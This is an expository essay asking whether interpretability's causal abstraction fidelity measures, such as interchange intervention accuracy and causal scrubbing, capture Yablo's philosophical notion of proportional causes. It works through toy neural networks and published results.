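# Whether Causal Abstraction Fidelity Formalises Explanatory Proportionality

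## What do causal abstraction and proportionality require?

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple description of a system accurately represents the causal workings described by a more detailed one. Researchers have applied it to weather patterns, epidemics and human brains, and much recent work applies it to artificial neural networks. In this work, a researcher proposes that a network solves a task by following a simple algorithm. She then changes something inside the network, makes the corresponding change in the algorithm, and checks whether the two still agree. The better they agree under such changes, the higher the algorithm's fidelity.

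Proportionality is a requirement from the philosophy of causation about how much detail the description of a cause should include. If a bird pecks at anything red, then "it pecked because the target was red" seems a better explanation than "it pecked because the target was scarlet", since the exact shade made no difference. It also seems better than "it pecked because the target was coloured", since the bird would not have pecked at a green target.

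Causal abstraction and proportionality are both about finding the right level of description. A level can be wrong because it leaves out something that matters or includes something that doesn't, and a proportional cause does neither. An algorithm with a perfect fidelity score may or may not avoid both faults, depending on the exact definitions.

### Networks and algorithms as causal models

A neural network is a long calculation in which each unit combines the numbers it receives according to a fixed rule, and the last units give the output. The numbers the inner units produce are the network's activations. An engineer can list every weight and follow every multiplication, so in one sense she knows all the causes of the network's behaviour. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) argues that she still lacks a description from which a person could grasp the principle on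 which the network works. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that looks for such descriptions.

Causal abstraction starts by treating the network as a causal model. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a range of possible values, and a rule for each variable that fixes its value from the values of others. In a network, the variables are the units and the rules are the weighted sums, which the engineer can read off. An intervention overrides one or more of these rules by holding variables at chosen values and letting everything downstream follow as usual. Interventions are difficult or impossible in an economy or a brain, but in a network they are exact and take a few lines of code.

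The high-level algorithm is also a causal model, but it is small and its variables have values that people can name. A tutorial from the Stanford AI Lab uses a network that adds three numbers correctly. Its correct answers don't show how it computes them. One hypothesis is that it adds the first two numbers, holds the third separately, and then adds the third to the sum. As a causal model, this algorithm has an intermediate variable for the sum of the first two numbers.

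Suppose a researcher suspects that a certain unit in the network plays the role of the algorithm's intermediate sum. She can test this with an interchange intervention, which means running a network on a base input while setting one part of it to the value it takes on a different, source input. Say the base input is 1, 3, 5 and the source input is 4, 5, 6. In the algorithm, the intermediate sum is 4 for the base input and 9 for the source input, so replacing the 4 with 9 makes the output 9 + 5 = 14. To make the same change in the network, she records the unit's activation on the source input, then runs the network on the base input with the recorded activation in place of the unit's own. An output of 14 is evidence for the hypothesis, and any other output counts against it. She doesn't need to know what any activation means, because she only transplants activations that the network itself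 produces.

### Alignment and exact abstraction

Testing an algorithm in this way requires an alignment, which pairs each high-level variable with a part of the network and maps that part's activations to the variable's values.

A small network shows what the map does. It is adapted from Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. The input is two pairs of binary digits, x₁, x₂ and x₃, x₄. The task is to answer "yes" if both pairs match or both pairs mismatch, and "no" if one matches and the other does not. The first inner layer has four units:

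h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄), h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃).

Write d₁ for h₁ + h₂ and d₂ for h₃ + h₄. Each is 0 if its pair matches and 1 if it does not. Four more inner units and an output unit then compute

y = max(0, |d₁ − d₂| − 0.99(d₁ + d₂)),

which comes to 0.01 when exactly one pair mismatches and to 0 otherwise. An output of 0 means "yes".

The obvious algorithm for the task has two intermediate variables. B₁ records whether the first pair is the same or different, B₂ does so for the second pair, and the output is "yes" if B₁ and B₂ match. The alignment pairs B₁ with the units h₁ and h₂ together. Its map sends the activations (0, 0) to "same" and (1, 0) and (0, 1) to "different". The map is undefined for all other combinations, which no input produces. The alignment pairs B₂ with h₃ and h₄ in the same way. Nothing in the algorithm corresponds to the second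 inner layer.

This alignment simplifies the network in three steps. Marginalisation drops a variable from a causal model and links its causes directly to its effects, and here it removes the second inner layer. A variable merge combines several variables into one, as with h₁ and h₂. A value merge treats several values of a variable as one. In this case, (1, 0) and (0, 1) become one value because the algorithm ignores which digit was larger. Geiger and colleagues prove that every alignment breaks down into these three steps. Questions of grain, meaning how many distinctions a description draws, arise in marginalisation and value merges because only those steps discard information.

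An algorithm is an exact abstraction of a network, under a given alignment, if every permitted intervention has matching effects at both levels. Let L be the network and H the algorithm. Let Run(L, i) be the values that all of L's variables take under intervention i. The alignment gives two translations: τ turns a state of the network into a state of the algorithm, and ω turns an intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm. Then H is an exact abstraction of L if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

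τ(Run(L, i)) = Run(H, ω(i)).

On the left, we intervene on the network and then translate the result, while on the right, we translate the intervention and then carry it out on the algorithm. Exact abstraction holds when both procedures always give the same result.

In the base input 0, 0, 0, 1, the first pair matches and the second does not, so the network answers "no". The source input 1, 0, 0, 0 gives h₁ and h₂ the activations (1, 0). Transplanting these into the base run makes d₁ = 1 and d₂ = 1, so y = 0 and the answer changes to "yes". The other route translates (1, 0) to "different" and sets B₁ to that value. Since B₂ is also "different", the algorithm answers "yes", and the two routes agree. They also agree for the source input 0, 1, 0, 0, which yields (0, 1), and this second agreement justifies treating (1, 0) and (0, 1) as one value.

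An intervention is permitted only if the alignment can translate it into a setting of the algorithm's variables. A researcher could force h₁ and h₂ to (1, 1), but no input produces that state and the alignment has no translation for it, so the network's behaviour there would not count against the algorithm. For inner variables, Geiger and colleagues build the map from actual runs. They give the network and the algorithm the same input and pair the network's activation with the algorithm's value. If two inputs produce the same activation but different values of the high-level variable, no such map exists and the abstraction fails.

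They also hand-built a larger network for a version of this task with three shapes in place of binary digits. The algorithm is an exact abstraction of this network across all 81 possible inputs, all 6,561 combinations of base and source when one intermediate variable is swapped, and all 531,441 when both are. In networks that learned the task from data, the researchers had to rotate the coordinates of a hidden layer to find parts that played the roles of B₁ and B₂.

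### Interchange intervention accuracy

Exact abstraction either holds or fails, and a researcher who finds agreement in 97 cases out of 100 will want to say so. Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of interchange interventions after which network and algorithm give the same output. As a formula,

IIA = E[ 1( Out(τ(Run(L, i))) = Out(Run(H, ω(i))) ) ], with i drawn from P.

Out picks the output variable from a full state, the function 1( ) equals 1 when the equation inside it holds and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over interventions drawn from a probability distribution P. If base and source are always the same input, swapping in the activation changes nothing, and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy, which is how often the network and the algorithm agree without intervention.

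The small network shows how IIA differs from ordinary accuracy. Suppose a researcher wrongly assumes that h₁ alone plays the role of B₁. The network still answers every input correctly, so a purely behavioural test does not reveal her mistake. She then transplants h₁ from source to base and sets B₁ in the algorithm to its value on the source. If the source's first pair is 0, 1, then h₁ is 0, and the transplant carries over no trace of the mismatch. Over all combinations of base and source, the network and algorithm give the same output in 11 cases out of 16, an IIA of about 69 per cent. Transplanting h₁ and h₂ together raises it to 100 per cent. (This calculation is a constructed illustration, not a published result.)

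IIA is narrower than exact abstraction in one respect, because it compares only outputs and not every variable in the algorithm. It also depends on P, since an intervention that never comes up under P cannot lower the score. Fidelity is the broader notion of how closely an algorithm matches the network under interventions. Other measures of fidelity may score near misses differently or combine the scores in another way.

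### Yablo's pigeon

The philosopher Stephen Yablo introduced proportionality in 1992 with the example of Sophie, a pigeon trained to peck only at red targets. When someone shows her a scarlet target, she pecks, which raises the question of whether the target's redness or its scarletness caused the peck. According to The Brains Blog's *Proportionality* (2021), Yablo holds that the claim that redness caused it is at least preferable, and more strongly that this claim is true and the one about scarletness is false.

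Yablo used the distinction in an argument about minds. When a person in pain winces, the brain state that accompanies her pain seems sufficient to cause the wince, so a sceptic may conclude that the pain itself does nothing. Yablo replies that the brain state is related to the pain roughly as scarlet is related to red. Had the same pain come with a different brain state, she would still have winced. This reply bears on algorithms because they too can be realised by many different lower-level states.

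The general idea, as Yablo, in *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*, puts it, is that effects should require their causes, so that "nothing less would have done", and that causes should be enough for their effects, so that "nothing more was needed". He makes this precise with one counterfactual notion, screening off. Set out in the terms of his 1997 paper "Wide Causation", the definitions are these:

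- x **screens off** y from an effect if, had x occurred without y, the effect would still have occurred.
- A cause is **enough for** an effect if it screens off all of its own more specific versions.
- A cause is **required by** an effect if none of its more general versions screens it off.
- A cause is **proportional** to an effect if it is both enough for the effect and required by it.

These conditions give the right result in Sophie's case. Had the target been red but not scarlet, for instance crimson, she would still have pecked. So red screens off scarlet, and scarlet is not required. The same holds for every other shade of red, so red is enough. A more general property, such as being brightly coloured, does not screen off red. Had the target been brightly coloured but not red, it might have been green, and then she would not have pecked. So red is required, and the more general property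 is not enough, because red is one of its specific versions.

Yablo insists that proportionality compares only more and less specific descriptions of the same thing. If a cause had to be more proportional than every other candidate, including events earlier or later in the same chain, hardly anything would qualify as a cause. A value merge meets this restriction because the coarse value describes the same network state as the fine one, but less specifically.

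### From properties to variables

Yablo's definitions apply to single properties or events and depend on judgements about what would have happened. In causal models, variables have several values, effects may be probabilistic, and the researcher can intervene. Fang and Zhang (2024), in *Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation*, adapt Yablo's definitions to causal models.

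They begin from a problem with coarse variables. The instruction "make the target red" leaves open which red to use, so an intervention on a coarse variable is ambiguous about what happens underneath. Sometimes the ambiguity is harmless. Let c be a value of a coarse variable C, covering a set of lower-level states x, and let p(E | do(x)) be the probability distribution over the effect E when someone brings about x. The value c has a determinate effect if the set

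{ p(E | do(x)) : x falls under c }

has exactly one member. Every way of making the target red then gives the same chance of pecking. When this holds for all of a variable's values, the variable satisfies determinacy: it has the same effect however it is realised at the lower level.

Determinacy is equivalent to Yablo's "enough for" condition. If every state under c has the same effect, then narrowing c to some of those states changes nothing, so c screens off all its refinements. Conversely, each single state under c is one of its refinements, so c can screen them all off only if they share one effect.

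Fang and Zhang then define a cause-variable C as proportional to E if C is determinate with respect to E and no proper coarsening of C is. The second part, the coarseness condition, plays the role of Yablo's "required by". A variable can meet either condition without the other, as a toy version of Sophie's world with four colours shows. Sophie pecks at scarlet and crimson and ignores green and blue.

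| Variable | Determinate? | Meets the coarseness condition? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| scarlet / not scarlet | No: crimson and green are both "not scarlet", and she pecks only at crimson | Yes: the only coarser variable lumps all four colours together and is not determinate |
| red / not red | Yes | Yes |
| scarlet / crimson / not red | Yes | No: merging scarlet with crimson keeps it determinate |
| scarlet / crimson / green / blue | Yes | No |

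There are fifteen ways to sort four colours into groups. Four of them are determinate, and of those only red / not red cannot be made coarser without losing determinacy. People often offer "scarlet or not", in the first row, as the standard example of a cause with too much detail. Its more serious fault as a variable is that one of its two values, "not scarlet", has too little detail.

Under their definition, one variable can also be a coarsening of another when the two cover different ranges of states. The variable scarlet / cyan does not cover crimson or green, yet it counts as a refinement of red / not red, because scarlet things are red and cyan things are not. The philosopher Laura Franklin-Hall had objected in 2016 that an earlier interventionist account of proportionality gave no reason to prefer red / not red to scarlet / cyan. Under the new definition, red / not red is preferable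 because scarlet / cyan has a proper coarsening that is still determinate.

The same rule had already appeared in machine learning, where Krzysztof Chalupka, Frederick Eberhardt and Pietro Perona wanted to recover large-scale causes from fine-grained data. They might start from the pixels of a camera image, for example, and ask what feature of it makes a self-driving car stop. Their method, causal feature learning, groups together all and only the states that have the same effect. Two states x and x′ go into the same group exactly when

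p(E = e | do(x)) = p(E = e | do(x′)) for every value e of E.

Applied to Sophie and the full range of hues, it returns two groups, the reds and the rest.

Among variables that sort the same set of states, the grouping this rule produces is the only proportional one. The "only" in the rule makes the grouping determinate, because no group contains two states with different effects. The "all" makes it meet the coarseness condition, because any two groups differ in effect, so joining them would produce a group that is not determinate. In any determinate grouping, each group lies wholly inside one of the rule's groups. Any other determinate grouping is therefore finer than the rule's, and it fails the coarseness condition because a coarser determinate variable exists.

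Yablo treats proportionality as a condition on being a cause at all, whereas Fang and Zhang treat it as one virtue of a causal explanation, which other virtues may outweigh. Fang and Zhang do not deny that scarlet caused the pecking, and they prove that determinacy passes from any variable to every finer one. They prefer the claim about red because it is more informative.

### Where the two ideas meet

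The literature on causal abstraction already refers to Yablo. Just after defining value merges, Geiger and colleagues retell his pigeon example, with crimson as the shade, and observe that citing crimson would suggest the wrong contrast, since the bird would also have pecked at scarlet. They conclude that "for a given explanatory purpose" a model should have a grain at which "cited causes can be proportional to their effects".

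The remark follows the definition and is not part of it. They define a value merge as any grouping of a variable's values. The formula for exact abstraction then tests whether the resulting algorithm matches the network, not whether the values could have been grouped further. They present proportional grain as something a researcher should want, given what she is trying to explain. In the later paper with Harding, Geiger and colleagues explicitly separate whether a system implements an algorithm, which is a question about causal structure, from whether citing the algorithm makes a good explanation, which also depends on the audience's goals, interests and background knowledge.

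The distinction is easy to overlook in the small network because the obvious algorithm happens to have the right level of detail. The activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same effect on the answer whatever the second pair is, and (0, 0) has a different effect. B₁, with its two values "same" and "different", is therefore the variable that causal feature learning would return. But a researcher could equally propose an algorithm whose first variable has three values, "same", "first digit larger" and "second digit larger", with a rule that treats the last two alike. By Yablo's standard, that algorithm includes a detail that makes no difference to the answer. This raises the question of whether a perfect fidelity score establishes both halves of proportionality or only determinacy.

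## What does a perfect interchange score show about lower-level detail?

Interchange interventions test determinacy almost directly. Many inputs give the algorithm's variable the same value but may produce different activations in the aligned part of the network. If all those activations count as one value, it should not matter which of them a researcher swaps in.

Take a base input b and two source inputs, s and s′, that give the algorithm's variable the same value v. If IIA is perfect over every combination of base and source, then

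network on b with the activation from s = algorithm on b with the variable set to v = network on b with the activation from s′,

where each term stands for an output. The middle term depends only on v, so the two activations must have the same effect on every base. This is slightly stronger than determinacy as Fang and Zhang define it, since they compare only the probabilities of the effect. If the outputs agree for each base, the probabilities agree too, however often each base comes up.

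A low interchange score alone does not show that a variable is indeterminate. An algorithm can have a determinate variable and still get its effect wrong. For example, an algorithm that outputs "no" wherever the network outputs "yes" would score zero.

A score just below perfect still gives a guarantee of sorts. Suppose that a fraction ε of all swaps produce a mismatch. Pick a base and a source at random, then pick a second source at random from those that give the variable the same value. The two swaps can lead to different outputs only if at least one of them is a mismatch, so this happens at most 2ε of the time. With an IIA of 97 per cent, two activations that count as the same value differ in effect in at most 6 per cent of such comparisons. (This bound, like the counts for small networks below, is a constructed illustration and not a published result.)

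### One swap, step by step

A two-unit network shows what a failure looks like. It comes from Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. The network takes two binary digits and has to answer "true" only if both are 1. It computes

h₁ = x₁ cos 20° − x₂ sin 20°, h₂ = x₁ sin 20° + x₂ cos 20°, O = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8,

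and a positive O means "true". It gets all four inputs right. The proposed algorithm has one variable, V₁, that copies the first digit and another, V₂, that copies the second, and it answers "true" if both are true. The natural first guess is to align V₁ with h₁ and V₂ with h₂.

To test the guess for V₁ with base 0, 1 and source 1, 1, a researcher proceeds as follows:

1. She runs the network on the source and records h₁, which is about 0.60.
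2. She runs it on the base, where h₁ is about −0.34 and h₂ about 0.94.
3. She overwrites h₁ with 0.60 and leaves h₂ alone. The output is now 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which means "false".
4. She sets V₁ to true in the algorithm. V₂ is already true on the base, so the algorithm answers "true", and the two disagree.

With 1, 0 as the source, h₁ is about 0.94, the output is 0.08, and the network and algorithm agree. Both sources make V₁ true, so one value of V₁ covers two activations, 0.60 and 0.94, that have different effects on the same base, which determinacy rules out. Of the sixteen combinations of base and source, only the one that sets h₁ to 0.60 on this base fails, so IIA for V₁ is 15 out of 16, or about 94 per cent.

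### Rotating before the swap

The algorithm is fine, and the fault lies in the alignment. If h₁ and h₂ are the coordinates of a point on a plane, the network has simply turned the input through 20°. Each unit therefore carries a mixture of both digits. Turning the point back gives new coordinates,

y₁ = h₁ cos 20° + h₂ sin 20°, y₂ = −h₁ sin 20° + h₂ cos 20°,

and these equal x₁ and x₂.

A distributed interchange intervention rotates a layer's activations, replaces some of the new coordinates with those from a source input, and rotates the result back. In the example, the base has coordinates (0, 1) and the source has (1, 1). Replacing the base's y₁ with the source's gives (1, 1), which rotates back to h₁ ≈ 0.60 and h₂ ≈ 1.28. The output is 0.08, or "true", as the algorithm predicts. The network and the algorithm now agree on all sixteen combinations.

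The same operation works in a layer with thousands of units. Let a(b) and a(s) be the layer's activations on base and source, and let R be the rotation. The researcher picks a subspace, meaning some of the directions in the rotated layer, and computes

new activation = R⁻¹( R a(s) inside the subspace + R a(b) everywhere else ).

Lower-level detail can occur both inside the subspace, where different points may stand for the same value, and outside it, where there may be activity that no variable of the algorithm accounts for. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a separate subspace for such extraneous activity, which should make no difference to behaviour. A perfect score covers both kinds of detail, because the swaps combine activity inside the subspace from different sources with activity outside it from different bases.

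### How the search finds a rotation

Nobody can guess the right rotation for a real layer, so Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search, which learns it by gradient descent, adjusting the rotation in small steps to reduce an error. At each step, the program draws a base and a source, computes what the algorithm would answer after the swap, and performs the swap in the network with the current rotation. The error is the cross-entropy between the two answers, which grows as the network gives the algorithm's answer a lower probability. The program adjusts only the rotation, not the network's weights.

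A rotation redescribes a layer without changing any distances in it, so it cannot itself compute much of the algorithm. More flexible, non-linear maps can, so success with one is harder to interpret.

The original method also needs to know how many directions the subspace should have. In a layer of 1,024 dimensions a thorough researcher would have to run the search 1,024 times. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, made the size learnable as well. They give the k-th rotated direction a weight

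M(k) = sigmoid((k − b₁)/β) × sigmoid((b₂ − k)/β),

where the sigmoid function rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The weight is close to 1 between the boundaries b₁ and b₂ and close to 0 outside them, so gradient descent can move the boundaries. As training goes on, the program lowers β, which sharpens the edges, and for the final evaluation it rounds every weight to 0 or 1.

The search optimises the rotation for its score on the training swaps, so a high score on those swaps would prove little. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025), a later application of the method, therefore measures the score on swaps held out from the search.

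### Two perfect scores with different detail underneath

The first large test used the hierarchical equality task, which extends the small network's matching task from the previous section to more kinds of object. The input is four objects, w, x, y and z, and the two comparisons are w = x and y = z. Geiger and colleagues trained a simple network until it made no mistakes, then searched for subspaces that play the roles of the two comparisons. They found an alignment with 100 per cent IIA.

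They also got 100 per cent on a language task, which was to judge whether one sentence entails another that differs from it in a single word. They used a pretrained language model and trained it further until it solved the task. The algorithm's intermediate variable has two values, which record whether the differing word in the first sentence entails the one in the second, as "dog" entails "mammal".

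The researchers then asked whether each subspace could be broken down further. In the equality network, the subspace for w = x contained no separate representations of w and x, so at that point the network had kept the result of the comparison and dropped the objects. The subspace for word entailment did split into one representation of the first word and one of the second, so although it had looked like a record of the relation, it held both words.

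The two scores are identical, and both support determinacy. Any entailing pair of words has the same effect on the answer as any other. But the language model still held the finer detail at the swapped location, while the equality network did not. A perfect score therefore shows that the output doesn't depend on which realisation is present, but not whether the network has discarded that information. This isn't a problem for Yablo's purposes, since a red target is always some particular shade and its redness can still be enough for the pecking.

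### The price task in Alpaca

Wu and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca, an instruction-following language model from 2023 with seven billion parameters. They told it to say yes if an item cost between two stated amounts, such as 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, and no otherwise. Prices ran from 0.00 to 9.99 dollars. They kept the two amounts 2.50 to 7.50 dollars apart because Alpaca made errors outside that range. Within it, Alpaca answered correctly 85 per cent of the time.

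The researchers proposed four algorithms that would each solve the task perfectly. They searched for each algorithm's variables in seven of the model's 32 layers, using a 4,096 by 4,096 rotation matrix, and reported the best of three runs. For comparison, they measured IIA with a random rotation.

| Algorithm | Intermediate variable | IIA with random rotation | Best IIA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
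| Left boundary | Is the price above the lower limit? | about 0.50 | 0.85 or more |
| Left and right boundary | The same, plus: is the price below the upper limit? | about 0.50 | 0.85 or more |
| Mid-point distance | The mid-point between the limits | about 0.60 | about 0.72 |
| Bracket identity | The two limits, as one interval | about 0.60 | about 0.72 |

The boundary algorithms look much better than the other two in this comparison. An IIA of 0.72 is only 0.12 above the 0.60 that a random rotation gets. Alpaca's errors roughly cap IIA at 0.85, although a swap occasionally corrects an error and pushes the score higher.

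The result supports determinacy less strongly than it appears to. The value "above the lower limit" has a vast number of realisations, since it covers every combination of price and lower limit in which the price is higher. With ε at 0.15, the bound given earlier allows two states that share a value to differ in effect in up to 30 per cent of comparisons, so the result doesn't show that they are interchangeable. Much of ε probably comes from Alpaca's ordinary mistakes, but IIA alone can't separate those from failures of determinacy.

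The low scores also don't conclusively refute the other two algorithms. The search covered only the positions from the first digit of the price to the end of the prompt, with the position just before that digit as a control. It could therefore have missed a representation of the interval earlier in the prompt. Wu and colleagues warn that a search may fail to find an alignment even when one exists.

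### Causal scrubbing

A related method tests only whether realisations of the same value are interchangeable. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* reasons that if a hypothesis about a network assigns two inputs the same value at some point, replacing one input's activation there with the other's should not affect the network's behaviour. The researcher makes such replacements at random and checks whether the behaviour stays the same. When the hypothesised algorithm has several layers of variables, she chooses replacements at each layer, working back from the output. Redwood Research applied the method to a small language model that continues repeated patterns and to a model that checks whether parentheses balance.

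The number of permitted swaps depends on the grain of the hypothesis. In the small matching network, the first pair of digits has four possible settings, so there are sixteen combinations of base and source. They produce only three different activations, because 0, 0 and 1, 1 both give (0, 0). The table counts what causal scrubbing does under four hypotheses about the first variable. (The counts are a constructed illustration.)

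| Values of the first variable | Permitted swaps | Swaps that change an activation | Swaps that change the answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| one value for everything | 16 | 10 | 8 |
| same / different | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| same / first digit larger / second digit larger | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| a separate value for each setting | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The coarsest hypothesis fails half its swaps, as it should. The hypothesis with "same" and "different" passes a real test, because two of its swaps exchange (1, 0) and (0, 1) without changing the answer. The three-valued hypothesis also passes, but without being tested, since all six of its permitted swaps replace an activation with an identical one. Under the finest hypothesis, the only permitted source is the base itself, so no genuine swap is possible.

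In any network, splitting a value into finer ones can only make the test easier to pass. If a value covers m + n inputs and a researcher splits it into two values covering m and n, she removes 2mn permitted swaps and adds none. At the extreme, the hypothesis that a network stores the entire input until the last step and then answers would pass causal scrubbing for any network, because the test would never replace anything.

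Interchange interventions don't have this weakness. The researcher also makes swaps that change the variable's value and compares the result with the algorithm's prediction, so all sixteen combinations are available under every hypothesis in the table. The store-everything algorithm then has to predict the outcome of each swap correctly, though it may well be able to.

The methods differ in other ways too:

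- **How they count errors.** In its original form, causal scrubbing compares the average behaviour before and after the replacements. If one swap turns a "yes" into a "no" and another does the reverse, the errors can cancel. IIA counts each as a mismatch.
- **How they treat shared activations.** If one activation feeds two later parts of the network, causal scrubbing can give each part a replacement from a different input. An ordinary interchange intervention gives both the same one. Here causal scrubbing is the stricter test, but the number of replacements can grow exponentially with the size of the hypothesis.

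### Activations that no input produces

An interchange intervention can only set part of a network to activations that the network produces on some input, though that part could take many other values. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) states that a perfect IIA for all variables means that "all possible interventions" have the same effect at both levels, which is too strong if read literally.

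Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, call the restricted relation interchange abstraction. They show that constructive abstraction, which requires agreement for every setting of the aligned parts, implies interchange abstraction, but that the reverse does not hold in general.

In the small matching network, suppose a researcher counts the first pair as "same" whenever h₁ = h₂. This rule is correct for all three activations that inputs produce, so IIA is perfect. Now suppose she forces both units to 1, which no input does. Her rule classifies (1, 1) as "same", but d₁ is then 2, and the network outputs 0.02 if the second pair matches and 0 if it does not, just as it would if the first pair were different. Her value "same" therefore has realisations with opposite effects, which no interchange intervention would reveal.

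Leaving (1, 1) without a translation, as in the previous section, avoids the problem. This is reasonable for someone who wants to explain what the network does on its actual inputs. The missing translation matters more to someone who plans to edit activations by hand or expects inputs outside the tested range.

### Agreement on the output only

IIA compares only outputs, so it can also be perfect when one of the algorithm's inner variables matches nothing in the network. For example, we could add a spare unit to the small network, with an activation that is always 0 and no connection to the output. We could then add a variable to the algorithm that records whether the first digit is 1 but doesn't affect the answer, and align it with the spare unit. Swapping the values of either one leaves the output unchanged, so IIA stays at 100 per cent.

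The variable is nevertheless fictitious, and exact abstraction fails, because the activation 0 corresponds to both of its values. The right conclusion, drawn in the tutorial from the Stanford AI Lab, is that a part plays no causal role in behaviour if swapping its value never affects that behaviour.

A third method, locally consistent abstraction, would catch the mistake. It learns an explicit map for every variable and checks each step of the algorithm separately, without following the effects through to the output. But it can miss other errors. Suppose a network stores one digit in three units and answers with the majority. On ordinary inputs the three always agree, so a local check can accept an algorithm that uses only the first unit. A single interchange intervention on that unit exposes the error, because the majority stays the same while the algorithm predicts a new answer.

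The same network shows why researchers should swap several parts at once. Swapping one unit at a time never changes the network's answer, so it can't rule out an algorithm in which none of the three units has any effect and the answer comes straight from the input. Swapping two together does rule it out, because the network's answer then changes whenever base and source differ.

Checking only the output is less of a problem for determinacy than for exact abstraction. Determinacy is relative to an effect, so if the effect of interest is the network's answer, the answer is the right thing to compare. But a perfect score doesn't carry over to other effects. Two activations could be interchangeable with respect to the answer and still affect an intermediate variable in the algorithm differently.

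### Sampled swaps

The argument at the start of this section assumed that the researcher had tried every swap. She can do this for a hand-built network with 81 inputs. The price task, with amounts in whole cents, has about 250 million possible combinations of price and limits. That gives about 6 × 10¹⁶ pairs of base and source, so any score on this task comes from a tiny sample of them.

If a thousand randomly chosen swaps produce no mismatch, the true rate of mismatches is very probably below 0.3 per cent. If so, the bound given earlier implies that two realisations of the same value differ in effect in fewer than 0.6 per cent of comparisons. This is strong evidence that determinacy generally holds, but the test could still have missed a rare activation with a quite different effect, and which swaps are rare depends on how the researcher draws them.

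A perfect interchange score comes close to establishing determinacy, the first half of proportionality. If the researcher has tried every swap, the score proves determinacy with respect to the output for all activations that inputs produce. If she has tried a large held-out sample, it makes widespread exceptions unlikely. The proof compares only sources that give the variable the same value, so it does not establish the coarseness condition, which depends on sources with different values having different effects.

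## Can a needlessly fine-grained algorithm score perfectly?

Yes, and the quickest example is the network itself. Take the network L as its own high-level algorithm, pair every unit with itself, and let both translations leave everything unchanged. The condition for exact abstraction becomes

Run(L, i) = Run(L, i),

which holds for every intervention i. IIA is 100 per cent too, because two copies of one network always give the same output. This "algorithm" contains every weight and every activation, including all the detail that makes no difference to the answer.

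The definition of exact abstraction allows this case, although nobody would offer it as an explanation, and it also allows less obvious ones. Geiger and colleagues prove that any reversible redescription of a network's variables, such as a rotation of a layer, also matches the network under interventions. Such a redescription changes the coordinates but keeps all the detail. They also note that if a second model matches the first and a third matches the second, then the third matches the first.

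The three steps that turn the small matching network from the first section into its algorithm form a chain of this kind. After the first two steps (dropping the second inner layer and merging units), each merged variable still has the three values (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Only the last step reduces these values to "same" and "different". All four models, counting the network itself, are exact abstractions of the network, but only the last has no needless values in its intermediate variables.

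### Determinacy survives refinement

A theorem from Fang and Zhang explains why extra detail does no damage to the property that interchange interventions test. They call X a determinate cause of Y if it meets two conditions. X must have determinate effects on Y, and it must make a difference to Y, which means that it has two values x₁ and x₂ with

p(Y | do(x₁)) ≠ p(Y | do(x₂)).

Their Theorem 1 states that if X is a determinate cause of Y, then every refinement of X is too.

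1. Every value x′ of X′ falls under some value x of X. All the lower-level states under x have the same effect on Y. The states under x′ are among them, so they share that effect, and X′ is determinate.
2. The values x₁ and x₂ each have at least one refinement in X′. Call these x₁′ and x₂′. By the first step, x₁′ has the same effect as x₁, and x₂′ has the same effect as x₂. Since x₁ and x₂ differ in effect, so do x₁′ and x₂′, and X′ makes a difference to Y.

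The philosophers Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober had already pointed out in 2007 that difference-making passes down to finer variables. Fang and Zhang add that determinacy does too. The theorem doesn't hold in the other direction, because a coarser variable may group states with different effects under one value.

The theorem also explains why Fang and Zhang find the claim about red / not red more informative. That claim entails the same claim about scarlet / cyan and every other refinement, but none of those entails it. But the theorem counts against inferring proportionality from a fidelity score, because a test of determinacy can detect a variable that is too coarse, while a variable that is too fine will pass.

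### Refining a variable inside an algorithm

Theorem 1 is about one cause and one effect. A variable in the middle of an algorithm is usually both, since it depends on earlier variables and influences the output. Splitting its values makes it a finer cause, which is harmless. But it also becomes a finer effect, so the earlier variables may no longer determine its value.

Suppose a researcher describes the matching network with a coarse input variable A₁, which records only whether the first two digits match, and lets B₁ copy A₁. She then splits B₁'s value "different" into "first digit larger" and "second digit larger". When A₁ is "different", it doesn't determine which of the two new values B₁ should take. B₁ now has no rule, so the result isn't a causal model. The researcher can repair the algorithm by splitting A₁ in the same way.

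In a network without randomness, she can always make a repair of this kind. If the new distinction is present in the aligned part of the network, she can keep refining earlier variables until they determine it. At worst, she ends up with the complete input, which determines every activation. Later variables need no repair, because their rules can treat the new values the same way they treated the old one. Adding one needless distinction may therefore require adding others, but a faithful algorithm that contains it still exists.

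### Three candidates for one variable

The matching network shows how fidelity scores treat different amounts of detail. The comparison of candidates below and the other small calculations in this section are constructed illustrations, not published results.

A researcher aligns the units h₁ and h₂ with a variable B₁ and considers three versions of it:

- **Two values:** the first pair's digits are the same or different.
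- **Three values:** the digits are the same, the first is larger, or the second is larger.
- **Four values:** B₁ records the exact pair, which is 0,0 or 0,1 or 1,0 or 1,1.

In each version, the algorithm uses the value of B₁ to work out whether the first pair matches, then compares the result with B₂, which still has two values. It answers "yes" if both pairs match or neither does.

Take the base input 1, 1, 1, 0 and the source input 0, 1, 0, 0. The source gives h₁ and h₂ the activations (0, 1). Transplanting them into the base run makes d₁ = 1, while d₂ is already 1, so

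y = max(0, |1 − 1| − 0.99 × 2) = 0,

and the network answers "yes". The three versions of the algorithm set B₁ to "different", "second digit larger" and "0,1" respectively. All three values imply a mismatch in the first pair. The base's second pair is also a mismatch, so all three versions answer "yes".

The other swaps work the same way. After a swap, the network's answer depends only on whether the source's first pair matches and whether the base's second pair matches. Each version of the algorithm bases its prediction on those same two facts. The 16 possible inputs give 256 combinations of base and source, and all three versions agree with the network on every one.

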